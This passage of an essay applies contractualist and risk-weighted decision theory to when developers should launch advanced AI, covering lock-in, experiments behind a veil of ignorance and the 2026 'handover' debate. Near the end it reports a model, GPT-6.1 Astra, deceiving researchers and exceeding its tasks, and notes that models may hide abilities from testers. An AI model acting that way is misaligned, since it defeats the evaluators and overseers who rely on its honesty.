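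Defenders could reply that the example breaks Rawls's conditions, because it gives exact probabilities and because someone who hopes to live for centuries cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. Real decisions about AI come closer to meeting the condition about probabilities, since nobody knows how large the risk is. But this doesn't help the defenders, because the worst outcomes are just as bad when the probabilities are unknown.

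They could also apply maximin to people's prospects instead of to outcomes, and make the worst prospects as good as possible. This breaks the tie in favour of launching at once. Launching gives everyone alive a 90% chance of the long good life, while waiting leaves the man of eighty with almost no chance of it. Anyone who chose maximin out of caution would find this result odd.

A better defence is that Rawls never meant maximin to settle such questions. Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo (2021) explain in *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements* that he did not think even the difference principle was suitable between generations, because it could leave later generations with no savings. People behind the veil could use maximin to choose basic institutions, and so refuse any that leave some people permanently without political rights. They would then have a strong objection to lock-in,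 but they would need another rule to choose a launch date.

### Expected utility and risk-weighted choice

Harsanyi objected that maximin requires people to give up large gains for a negligible improvement in the worst position. As Wolf and Dron (2015) recount in *Intergenerational Sharing of Non-Renewable Resources*, he thought maximin was rational only for someone infinitely averse to risk. In his own version, the person choosing assumes that she has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. She therefore prefers the society with the highest average well-being.

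The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a position between the two in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). She thinks rational people may give worse outcomes extra weight without giving them all the weight. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she illustrates this with a choice of career. Someone has a 10% chance of succeeding as a musician, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 99% chance of succeeding as a lawyer, which would be worth 1. Failure at either is worth nothing. The expected utility of music is 1 and that of law is 0.99, so an expected utility maximiser chooses music. A more cautious person might square the chance of success before multiplying. Music is then worth 0.1 and law about 0.98, and she would choose law even if success in music were worth 90.

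For an option with three outcomes, worth *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ from worst to best, the general formula is:

value = *u*₁ + *r*(chance of at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(chance of at least *u*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂)

Here *r* is the person's risk function, which gives the weight she puts on a chance *p* of doing better. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², she is cautious. Buchak tentatively suggests that a reasonable person might care about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as the better half, but not much more. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance that things go well.

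The table applies these rules to the launch-or-wait example, with the long good life worth 100 and missing it worth nothing.

| Rule | Alive now: launch now | Alive now: wait | Any of 108 billion possible people: launch now | Any of 108 billion possible people: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 90 | 82.8 | 90 | 96.9 |
| Cautious, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 81 | 68.6 | 81 | 93.8 |
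| Worse half counts five times as much | 76.2 | 61.4 | 76.2 | 92.1 |

Caution lowers the options' values but never changes which option is better, because each person here has only two possible outcomes. However cautious she is, she should want the better outcome to be as likely as possible.

Attitudes to risk matter more when there is an outcome between the best and the worst, such as a few more decades of ordinary life. Suppose everyone who waits gets at least those decades. This assumption favors waiting, since some people will die tomorrow. For a woman who knows she is alive now, waiting is the better choice if the extra decades are worth more than 42% of the long good life. The figure falls to 40% if she squares her chances, and to 38% at Buchak's limit of reasonable caution. So caution makes waiting slightly more attractive to her, but learning that she might be one of the later people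 would make it much more so.

Other philosophers dispute Buchak's use of the veil. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), Weithman rejects the equal-chance assumption she takes from Harsanyi. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel objects that her method can recommend choices that go against what every rational person affected would prefer.

### Caution on behalf of others

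People may take risks with their own lives that they should not take with other people's. Buchak imagines driving a carpool and finding that the seat belts in the back are broken. She would need the passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late, even if all of them would have preferred to skip the repair.

From such cases she derives what she calls the Risk Principle. When we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we know, we should use that attitude. When we don't know it, we should choose as if they were as cautious as a reasonable person could be, so that they can't complain that we took more risk for them than they would have taken themselves. Tastes have no such default, so someone buying ice cream for a friend may guess between chocolate and vanilla on the slightest evidence.

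Nobody knows how future people will feel about risk, so Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. In her climate example, one policy lets industry grow freely and gives future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of a benefit worth 500. A stricter policy cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but gives up the benefit. The free policy has the higher expected utility, at −25 against −100. With a risk function of *p* raised to the power 2.5, which is close to Buchak's limit, the strict policy is better, at about −248 against −764.

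In the launch-or-wait example, later people lose nothing by waiting, so they would prefer it whatever their attitude to risk. But the more cautious they are, the stronger their complaint against launching now. Suppose the bad outcome is lock-in, and that it is as bad for them as missing the good life altogether. By expected utility, launching now lowers each later person's chance of the good life by eight percentage points. At Buchak's limit, the loss is equivalent to about 19 points. The man of eighty still loses more by waiting than each of them loses by launching now, but the ratio falls from eleven to four or five, depending on his own attitude to risk.

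### When caution favours extinction

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that if total utilitarians should be cautious on behalf of future generations, they may have to hasten extinction, even though caution might seem to be a reason to try harder to prevent it. Extinction has a known and limited value, while a surviving humanity might flourish or suffer on an enormous scale.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) models four possible futures. In the best, which he gives a chance of one in 100,000, ten billion people at a time live extraordinarily happy lives for a billion years. In the worst, which he gives a chance of one in ten million, the same number live in unremitting pain for just as long, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. In the third, which has a chance of one in 100, humanity dies out within a century. The remaining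 probability goes to a middling future.

A donor can support a Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction slightly less likely, or a Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity and makes extinction more likely by the same amount. By expected utility, the Happy Future Fund is far better. But if the donor's risk function is *p* raised to the power 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation is better. This risk function is only moderately cautious. A birdwatcher who had it would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

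The reversal comes from how the formula weights small probabilities. It gives the one-in-100,000 chance of the happy future a weight of only about one in 32 million, and the one-in-ten-million chance of misery a weight of about one in seven million. Misery therefore gets nearly five times the weight of the happy future, even though it is a hundred times less likely.

Pettigrew thinks this applies to bold donors as well as cautious ones. He imagines a climber who is leading seven others on the same rope and must decide, without consulting them, whether the group should attempt a dangerous section. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, the more cautious among them should count for more. Most people are averse to risk, and he expects them to remain so, which means even a bold donor should choose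 cautiously on their behalf. He rejects Buchak's stricter rule, which could let one very cautious person stop a government from building nuclear power stations that nearly everyone wants.

He is agnostic about whether to accept his conclusion. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the longtermists' theory of value or their consequentialism, the view that what people ought to do depends only on the value of outcomes.

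The result depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If both extreme futures were a thousand times more likely, the happy one would have a chance of one in 100 and the miserable one a chance of one in 10,000. The happy future would then get a weight of one in 1,000 and the miserable one about one in 6,700, so the donor should prevent extinction after all.

In the launch-or-wait example, survival is likely and usually goes well. Suppose some surviving futures are miserable, and as bad as the good ones are good. Someone who maximizes expected utility should want to cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2% as long as fewer than half of the surviving futures are miserable. Squaring the chances lowers that limit only to about 47%.

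Pettigrew also finds that if the Happy Future Fund spends part of its money on making good futures more likely, moderately cautious donors soon prefer it to the Quiet End Foundation, even if the foundation does the same. More cautious donors need a larger improvement. On his argument, it might be a mistake for developers to use a delay for research that only kept humanity alive, but research that also prevented lasting oppression would be much easier to defend.

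### Respect for people who may never exist

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) argues that respect for other people's attitudes to risk cannot support Pettigrew's conclusion. His example involves a 100-ticket lottery and two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who are equally rich and equally cautious. Someone must choose between these options for them.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
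|---|---|---|---|
| **Option E** | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| **Option F** | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F. It gives Afryea $1 million for certain, which she prefers to a gamble that might leave her with nothing. It gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million, and he thinks the bigger prize is worth the slightly lower chance. Yet whichever ticket comes up, both options pay out the same two amounts, and they differ at most in who gets which amount.

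Pettigrew adds up everyone's well-being in each outcome before applying the risk function, so he has no reason to prefer F. Mogensen thinks that anyone who chose E, knowing that both people wanted F, would fail to respect them. But someone who cares only about how good outcomes are must be indifferent between E and F. Respect for people's attitudes to risk is therefore a reason for contractualists to choose F, but not for the total utilitarians Pettigrew was addressing.

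Pettigrew answered an earlier draft of this argument in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). He holds that a theory of value can settle how good each outcome is, but not which attitude to risk to use. In his view, only that attitude, not the final choice, has to be justifiable to the people affected. Mogensen replies that E would have been permissible under any attitude to risk, so someone who defends it by pointing to Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes has not really taken them into account.

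A contractualist could instead work out each person's prospects by her own attitude to risk and then compare or combine them. But this breaks down when some people exist in only some outcomes, because a person has no level of well-being in an outcome where she never exists. Mogensen considers three ways round this:

- **Count only people who are certain to exist.** He finds this reasonable, but it makes the principle nearly irrelevant to the distant future.
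- **Treat never existing as a well-being of zero.** He finds this incredible, since people who don't exist no more have a level of well-being than logic has a temperature.
- **Work out each person's prospects on the assumption that she exists.** This can make adding a good life look bad.

He illustrates the last problem with three equally likely outcomes, which have total well-being of 4, 10 and 10. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble is worth 6.67. Now suppose that in the third outcome an extra person, Csaba, exists and has a life slightly worth living. Nobody else is affected, but the gamble's value falls to 4.56. The second and third outcomes now contain the same people, so the method combines them into one event. Afryea gets 10 in one outcome and nothing in the other, and Beom-seok gets the reverse. The method discounts both of their prospects for risk, although the total would be at least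 10 in either outcome.

This difficulty affects lock-in as well as extinction, because the launch date changes who is born. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that a version of the non-identity problem undermines the case for deferring to future people's attitudes to risk. They doubt that we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all.

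A veil of ignorance avoids part of the problem. A woman behind it considers her own prospects, so she doesn't need to know the prospects of each possible person. But any caution then comes from her own attitude to risk, and no longer from respect for other people's attitudes.

### What people choose in experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi both relied on claims about how people would choose behind a veil. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested these claims with groups of five in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each group had to agree unanimously on how to distribute income before a lottery assigned its members their places. Wolf and Dron report that 77.8% of groups chose to maximise average income above a guaranteed minimum. Only 12.3% chose Harsanyi's unconstrained average, and one group chose maximin.

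Experiments about later generations have to use people who already exist. The players' choices never affect who the other players are or whether they are born, and the worst result is a smaller payment, so these experiments don't test how people would choose about extinction. They do test whether hiding people's place in the order of generations makes them share, and whether they keep their agreements once they learn it.

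Wolf and Dron had 120 students at the University of Freiburg play in groups of five, with each student representing a generation. The first player took as much as she liked from €20 and passed on the rest, and each later player did the same. Some groups played without talking. Others first had five minutes of anonymous chat to reach a non-binding agreement on how to divide the money, either knowing their positions or behind a veil that hid them.

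| | No discussion | Discussion, positions known | Discussion behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's average share | €11.84 | €4.50 | €7.33 |
| Last player's average share | €0 | €2.30 | €1.78 |
| Inequality (Gini index, where 0 is equal) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Talking seemed to make sharing more equal, but the veil seemed to make it less equal. Wolf and Dron suggest that players who knew their positions could picture a real person at the end of the line, while those behind the veil may have treated the game as a lottery. The findings are tentative because there were only 24 groups, and even the effect of talking on the first player's share was significant only at the 10% level. Wolf and Dron later published the experiment as *The effect of an experimental veil of ignorance on intergenerational resource sharing* (2020). Klaser and colleagues report that agreements behind the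 veil did not make the division fairer than when players could not communicate.

Klaser and colleagues also objected that Wolf and Dron had put all the generations behind one veil, whereas Rawls's choosers all belong to the same generation. In their own experiment at the University of Trento, with 141 participants, each generation was a group of three, and a chain could last up to five generations. A group received €21, and each member could take up to €7. If the group left at least €6, the next group received a fresh €21. If not, the chain ended and all later groups got only the €3 fee for turning up.

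Without a veil, six of eight chains ended with the first generation. When groups instead voted on a rule before learning their place in the chain, 18 of 20 agreed to keep the chain going. Of the 24 people who then got to play, 19 followed their group's rule. Yet no chain lasted beyond the second generation, and people took €5.50 on average, slightly more than the €5.30 taken by those who had made no agreement.

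Those 19 include three members of a group that had voted to end the chain and took everything. Of the 21 people who had agreed to continue, 16 kept their word. If each member of a group has a 76% chance of keeping their word and one defector is enough to end the chain, a group passes on the money only about 44% of the time, and a chain of five generations survives about 4% of the time. The one-defector rule is strict, but a launch of dangerous AI could be similar, since one developer might be able to endanger everyone. The defectors gained only €2 each, much less than a company might expect from launching first.

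*If future generations had a say* (Farjam, 2019) reports an online experiment in which later players could veto what earlier players took from a shared resource. The veto made sharing fairer, but players overall used the resource less efficiently. Later players vetoed more carefully when a veto would also hurt generations still to come. Early players did not take less when more generations were to follow, which suggests that large numbers of future people may not by themselves make anyone more restrained.

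The largest of these experiments is about AI, though not about later generations. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for the five studies in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, where some fields had many more trees than others. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the worst-off players or maximize the group's total harvest by helping those with the best fields.

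In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as among people who knew their field. The odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest studies, and 4.5 times as high in a study that told participants they were playing with bots. The last study, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words, found no significant effect.

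Participants then moved to a new field and said whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have gained by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. This result is more encouraging than the broken chains in Trento, but the second round was hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping their choice.

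Weidinger and colleagues also compared people's reasons for their choices. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness explained 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained only 6.5%. People gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been rationalising. But if the finding is right, Rawls, Harsanyi and Buchak may all focus too much on how a self-interested person should gamble, because not knowing their own position also leads real people to think about fairness.

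All the participants in the first three studies lived in Britain. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) reports that the researchers would like to see whether the results hold in other regions and cultures. The researchers offered only two principles, leaving out the guaranteed minimum that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. Participants also decided whom a helpful AI should assist, not how much danger anyone should accept to have it.

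## Constructivism and the values of later people

In the launch-or-wait example, everyone behind the veil wanted the same thing, a long good life. But the people deciding what makes a life good are alive now, and someone born in 2300 may have quite different ideas. That difference matters little if later people can reverse today's policies, but a great deal if AI systems could keep applying today's ideas for centuries.

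### Justifying the procedure

Contractualist political theories use a procedure, such as the original position, to justify principles of justice. Arrhenius and Andersson point out that these theories also need a reason to use that procedure instead of another.

Some philosophers look for this reason in facts that hold in every society. Thomas Hobbes argued that rational, self-interested people without a government would choose an absolute sovereign. Scanlon starts from a moral idea, but what a person can *reasonably* reject is supposed to be the same everywhere. On theories like these, one person picked at random could do the reasoning for everyone, including people not yet born.

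Rawls's later work starts instead from beliefs that citizens of a democracy already share, at least implicitly. He thinks they regard one another as free and equal, and he intends the veil of ignorance to express what this implies for their choice of principles. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman similarly expects people who disagree about most things to accept the same rules for political argument, each for their own reasons. Arrhenius and Andersson use "constructivist" only for theories of this kind, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning.

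Anyone who builds a procedure from shared beliefs has to decide whose beliefs to use.

### The new assignment problem

Arrhenius and Andersson call this the "new assignment problem". It differs from the question of who attends the meeting behind the veil, because later people could be fully represented there and still be at a disadvantage. For Rawls's theory, the argument runs as follows:

1. People behind the veil don't know what they value in life, so they compare principles by the "primary goods" each would give them. These are basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.
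2. Rawls derives this list from what people need as free and equal citizens, and he takes that idea of a citizen from the political culture of present-day democracies.
3. Political cultures change. The culture of two hundred years ago would have produced a rather different list.
4. People born in 2300 may therefore have a different list again, but the people behind the veil will use ours to decide what is good for them.

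This conflicts with Rawls's own commitment to neutrality. He wants the state to avoid taking sides between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and hopes to do so with a list of goods they can all accept. Imposing a list that some living citizens do not accept would not be neutral, and the same seems true of future citizens.

Rawls could reply that the list never changes because all human beings share certain interests. But his later theory was meant to avoid appealing to facts that hold in every society.

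The problem hardly affects the choice of launch date in the example, since nearly any list of primary goods would favour staying alive. It matters more for what developers should build. Suppose a company instructs a superintelligent system to distribute today's primary goods fairly forever. People in 2300 might care most about something missing from the list, such as having parts of their lives free of machines, but the system would keep offering them income and opportunities.

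### Whether ideals endure

A defender of Rawls could say the ideal of free and equal persons is well established and can last even as people's understanding of it changes. Arrhenius and Andersson answer that different interpretations of the same ideal can produce different lists. Rawls thinks citizens are free partly because they can revise or abandon any of their ideas about the good life. The philosopher Michael Sandel objected that people's deepest commitments come from their communities and make them who they are, so anyone free in Rawls's sense would be "wholly without character". A society that agreed with Sandel could still believe in freedom and equality but care less about individual choice and more about belonging.

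They also answer that a democracy could become authoritarian and abandon the ideal altogether. They think this possibility, however unlikely, is enough to show a flaw in the theory. But the likelihood matters for practical decisions. An ideal that will probably last a century is a reasonable guide for a ten-year policy, but a poor guide for one that nobody can ever change.

Rawls sometimes presented his theory as applying only to modern constitutional democracies, so perhaps it need not cover a society that has stopped being one. Arrhenius and Andersson reply with the case of Ada, who is born while our society is still a liberal democracy, and Bea, who is born after it has become authoritarian. If it would be unjust to make Ada suffer because we used up natural resources, it would be just as unjust to do this to Bea.

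Another defence treats later generations like foreign peoples. Rawls allowed liberal societies to base their foreign policy on their own ideals, so perhaps we may base our treatment of later people on ours. But he also described a society as a system of cooperation that continues across generations with no expected end, which would make later people members of our society.

Bea's case also raises a difficulty for its inventors, who hold that she is free and equal whatever her society believes. Suppose she has grown up to think that some people are born to rule. We would then have to choose between protecting her equal status by giving her rights she does not want and respecting her values by letting her go without them. If we protect her status, we are again using present beliefs to decide what is good for her. So neutrality between generations cannot be all we owe her.

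### Ackerman's conversation with later citizens

In Ackerman's theory, anyone who holds power or resources must be able to justify holding them to any citizen who objects. The holder cannot do so by claiming to be a better person or to have a better idea of the good life. A citizen is someone able to take part in such conversations, which people not yet born cannot do. Ackerman's solution is that present citizens must prepare for the challenges younger people will make once they are old enough, and must leave the next generation at least as much "manna", his imaginary all-purpose resource, as they are guaranteed themselves.

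Nobody alive now will ever talk to people born centuries from now. If we used up something that only those people would need, we would never have to justify it to them.

Arrhenius and Andersson suggest a way to close this gap. Suppose each member of the first generation started with one grain of manna, and they leave 100,000 grains to 75,000 successors. The successors get more than one grain each, but if they use 75,000 grains and can produce only 25,000 more, they will leave just 50,000 for the next 75,000 people. The second generation cannot both live as well as its parents did and justify itself to its children, so it has a complaint against its parents. The same reasoning applies to every later generation. Arrhenius and Andersson object that this solution protects distant people only because someone we will meet would have to answer for their losses, much as Rawls's first theory protected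 them through family feeling.

The repair also seems to fail for lock-in, because it assumes that each generation can do something for the next. Suppose developers build a system whose values nobody can later change, and it serves the second generation well and the third badly. When the third generation demands an explanation, the second can truthfully say that it had no choice. Because this is a good answer, the second generation has no embarrassment to blame on the developers, and so it cannot pass the third generation's complaint on to them.

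### What developers assume when they act

According to *Of love, torture, sympathy and very*, a Times Higher Education review of Onora O'Neill's book *Towards Justice and Virtue*, the philosopher criticises Rawls for hidden liberal assumptions about the self, reason and motivation. She starts from what people already take for granted when they act, rather than from a society's shared beliefs.

Luzzatto (2021), in *Setting the scope of climate justice*, explains the method. Anyone whose actions affect other people assumes that those people exist, that her actions can reach them, and that they have limited abilities and can be hurt. She cannot coherently deny this when she asks whom she must treat justly. For example, torturing dissidents only makes sense if they can feel pain and resist, even if the torturers call them less than human. These assumptions are part of the action, so they count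 whether or not the torturers are aware of them.

Luzzatto extends the argument to people not yet born. Construction of Notre-Dame in Paris began in 1163 and took nearly two centuries, so the first builders relied on later people being able and willing to continue. Governments that take on long-term debt rely on later citizens to repay it. She also includes actions that impose foreseeable risks on later people, even if the actions can succeed without their help. Organisations that act in these ways must respect later people's autonomy, including their claim to whatever they need to live autonomous lives. This duty holds even if the organisations don't know who those people will be.

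The philosopher Melissa Barry objected to O'Neill's version on the grounds that a fraudster may assume only that his victim is rational enough to follow the sales pitch and gullible enough to believe it. That does not seem to commit him to respecting the victim as a fully rational person. Luzzatto replies that anyone who acts on the assumption that another person has any capacity for agency owes that person respect.

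An AI company that plans for decades probably assumes later people in this sense, since some of the customers and workers it relies on have not yet been born. But another company might plan to launch in two years and repay its investors in five. It would be strange if that company owed later people less because it had thought less about the future. Luzzatto largely avoids this result by including foreseeable risks, since a company's launch can expose later people to lock-in even if its business plan is short.

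The argument is strongest against deliberate lock-in. Making a system's values impossible to change is pointless unless later people might otherwise change them. A developer who does this therefore assumes that later people can judge values for themselves, and prevents them from acting on their judgment.

O'Neill's constructivism offers a weaker objection to risking extinction. A company that counts on later customers while risking everyone's death has a reckless plan, but if everyone dies, there will be no later people whose autonomy it has failed to respect. Her method also gives developers no way to weigh later people's freedom against the lives of the 1.24 billion living people who would die during a 20-year wait. The reviewer in Times Higher Education called her proposed rules "disappointingly meagre", and here the criticism seems fair.

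### How AI could bind later people

Every generation inherits institutions it did not choose. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, note that the United States Constitution still constrains American decisions, and that former colonies still struggle with institutions the colonisers installed. But rulers die, officials disobey and courts reinterpret old texts, so most arrangements eventually change. Advanced AI could remove some of these sources of change.

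One danger is concentrated power. Barrett and Schmidt cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that AI surveillance and longer lives could let dictators keep control for a very long time. Another danger is that an all-powerful AI system might permanently keep whatever values its makers gave it, even if those makers meant well.

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. If a government used AI to write its budgets, decide its court cases and run its defences, after some decades there might be nobody left who could do these jobs. Citizens would keep the legal right to overrule the system but might not understand it well enough to use that right. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who similarly fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

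### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever deliberately give up control to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI has proved better than people at tasks such as curing diseases and averting disasters, keeping human control would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars are statistically safer.

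Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea "terrible". Mills also listed earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

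Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which might be more efficient but would still take away people's self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but distinguished this from letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed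 AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover.

Amodei's distinction is useful whatever he believes, although some tasks fall on both sides of it. Designing a drug is clearly a task. An AI system could also decide which patients get the drug first, but that task involves a judgement about justice.

The comparison with self-driving cars fails for the same reason. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths make a car better, and the passenger still chooses where to go. People have no agreed measure of better government, partly because they disagree about what government is for. Choosing a measure for an AI system to follow permanently would impose today's list of goods on everyone born later.

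*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes one of the bolder arguments for a handover, from the writer Scott Alexander. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity. A supporter could add that such a system might treat later people more fairly than present voters do, and might adjust to their values as those changed. That would answer part of the new assignment problem. But present people would decide whether the system was aligned, and if they were wrong, later people could not correct them. Teslo also asks at what point most of humanity would consent to such a regime.

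People who reject a handover still have to say how they would avoid one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has urged people to resist what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people there share it because they see a handover as inevitable, not because they agree it would be good. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that the companies have a workable plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence.

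If he is right, opposing a handover means waiting, perhaps for a very long time, while people alive today die of ordinary causes.

### Reversible choices and binding protections

The new assignment problem is a reason to keep choices reversible. If people today cannot know what later people will value, they can at least leave those people free to decide. Barrett and Schmidt argue that people who are unsure which values are correct should avoid locking any in, and that free societies make it easier to experiment and to improve morally. The United States Constitution, for example, locked in a protection for the slave trade by barring any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. That protection expired after twenty years, but an AI system told to enforce it forever might still be enforcing it.

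The case for binding later people is that they may do terrible things to one another and to those who come after them. A majority could abolish elections or enslave a minority, and its grandchildren would have had no say. If every arrangement is reversible, people can also vote to give up the power to reverse their decisions. Germany's 1949 constitution, written after a democracy had become a dictatorship, bars amendments to its protection of human dignity and the basic principles of democracy.

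Constitutions often deal with this by making some changes slow. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of wanting to end self-government for good. If one generation can do this alone, the chance that it happens within 20 generations is 64%. If two successive generations must agree, and their opinions are independent, the chance falls to about 4%. Real generations influence their children, so the protection would be weaker, but it would still give people time to change their minds.

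A protection that keeps later people able to govern themselves is easier to defend than one that settles how they should live. It is not perfectly neutral, since Bea might sincerely prefer to be ruled. But she could leave decisions to rulers, or to an AI system, for as long as she liked, provided she did not give away the power of everyone born after her. Doing so would impose her values on them, which the new assignment problem gives present people reason to avoid.

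Even good protections could become harmful if a superintelligent system enforced them perfectly. Constitutions last partly because judges reinterpret them and because people can refuse to obey. A system that applied the 1949 understanding of human dignity forever would prevent later people from adopting a better one. But keeping a powerful system's values changeable is also risky, because a usurper could seize the means of changing them. Some reversible decisions also have irreversible results. If later people could lift a ban on a technology capable of killing everyone, one generation could lift it by mistake and cause human extinction. A permanent ban would avoid that risk, but it would also stop people from using the technology after they had learned to make it safe.

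Making lock-in reversible could also weaken the case for a long wait. Suppose a failed launch leads to lock-in instead of extinction, and the 100 billion later people are born evenly over a thousand years. If the lock-in is permanent, waiting 20 years spares an average of 8 billion of them. If people can undo it after 30 years, only about 3 billion are born while it lasts, and waiting spares an average of 240 million. That is far fewer than the 1.24 billion who die during the wait. Developers might therefore do more for later people by learning how to make their systems reversible than by delaying for 20 years, though the research could require some delay.

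## What follows for developers and governments

People who disagree about the best launch date can still agree about how developers and governments should choose one. Even someone who considers only people now alive has reason to want a short delay if developers use it well. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

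Suppose a two-year pause in the launch-or-wait example halved the risk of extinction, from 10% to 5%. About 124 million people would die during the pause. Even so, compared with an immediate launch, on average about 280 million more people now alive would get the long good life, and 5 billion more people would be born later. People now alive gain overall from the pause if it brings the risk below about 8.6%. Contractualists who look only at the strongest single complaint would still oppose the pause, siding with a patient who has a month to live. Most other views can accept some version of the duties below, though each duty has its critics.

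### Showing that a system is safe

Developers should have to show that a system is safe enough before they train, use or release it. The people they endanger could reasonably reject a principle that let a company go ahead just because nobody had proved the system dangerous. The company is best placed to investigate, and it may profit from not knowing.

In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to aircraft, and said the law should require technical testing for both. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that by November he wanted government agencies, or organisations they license, to test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This puts only part of the burden on developers. They would have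 to submit to the tests, but a regulator would have to find the risk unacceptable. Under a licensing system, the company would have to make the case for safety.

Tests may not be able to show that a model is safe. Häggström describes several weaknesses in the tests companies now use. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A capable model may hide its abilities or intentions from the testers. And testers have to run a model before they know whether running it is safe. These problems are smaller in aviation, because an aircraft does not behave differently when it is being inspected, and engineers can learn from crashes.

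By this standard, Anthropic has not yet shown that its models are safe, since METR found that the company's risk report could not confidently rule out misalignment. METR still agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and that reason disappears as models improve.

OpenAI came closer to accepting the burden in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but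 gave it up without waiting for proof of a catastrophe. However, OpenAI set the bar itself and judged whether the model met it, and by then its staff had already been running the model.

Bostrom and Aaronson could object that placing the burden of proof on developers alone assumes waiting is harmless. In the launch-or-wait example, 1.24 billion people die during a 20-year wait, so anyone who thinks letting people die is as bad as killing them will want advocates of delay to justify it too. A fair rule could let developers count those deaths in favour of launching, but also require them to estimate how much safer another year of research would make the launch. A developer without that estimate has not shown that it is the right time to launch.

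### One limit for every developer

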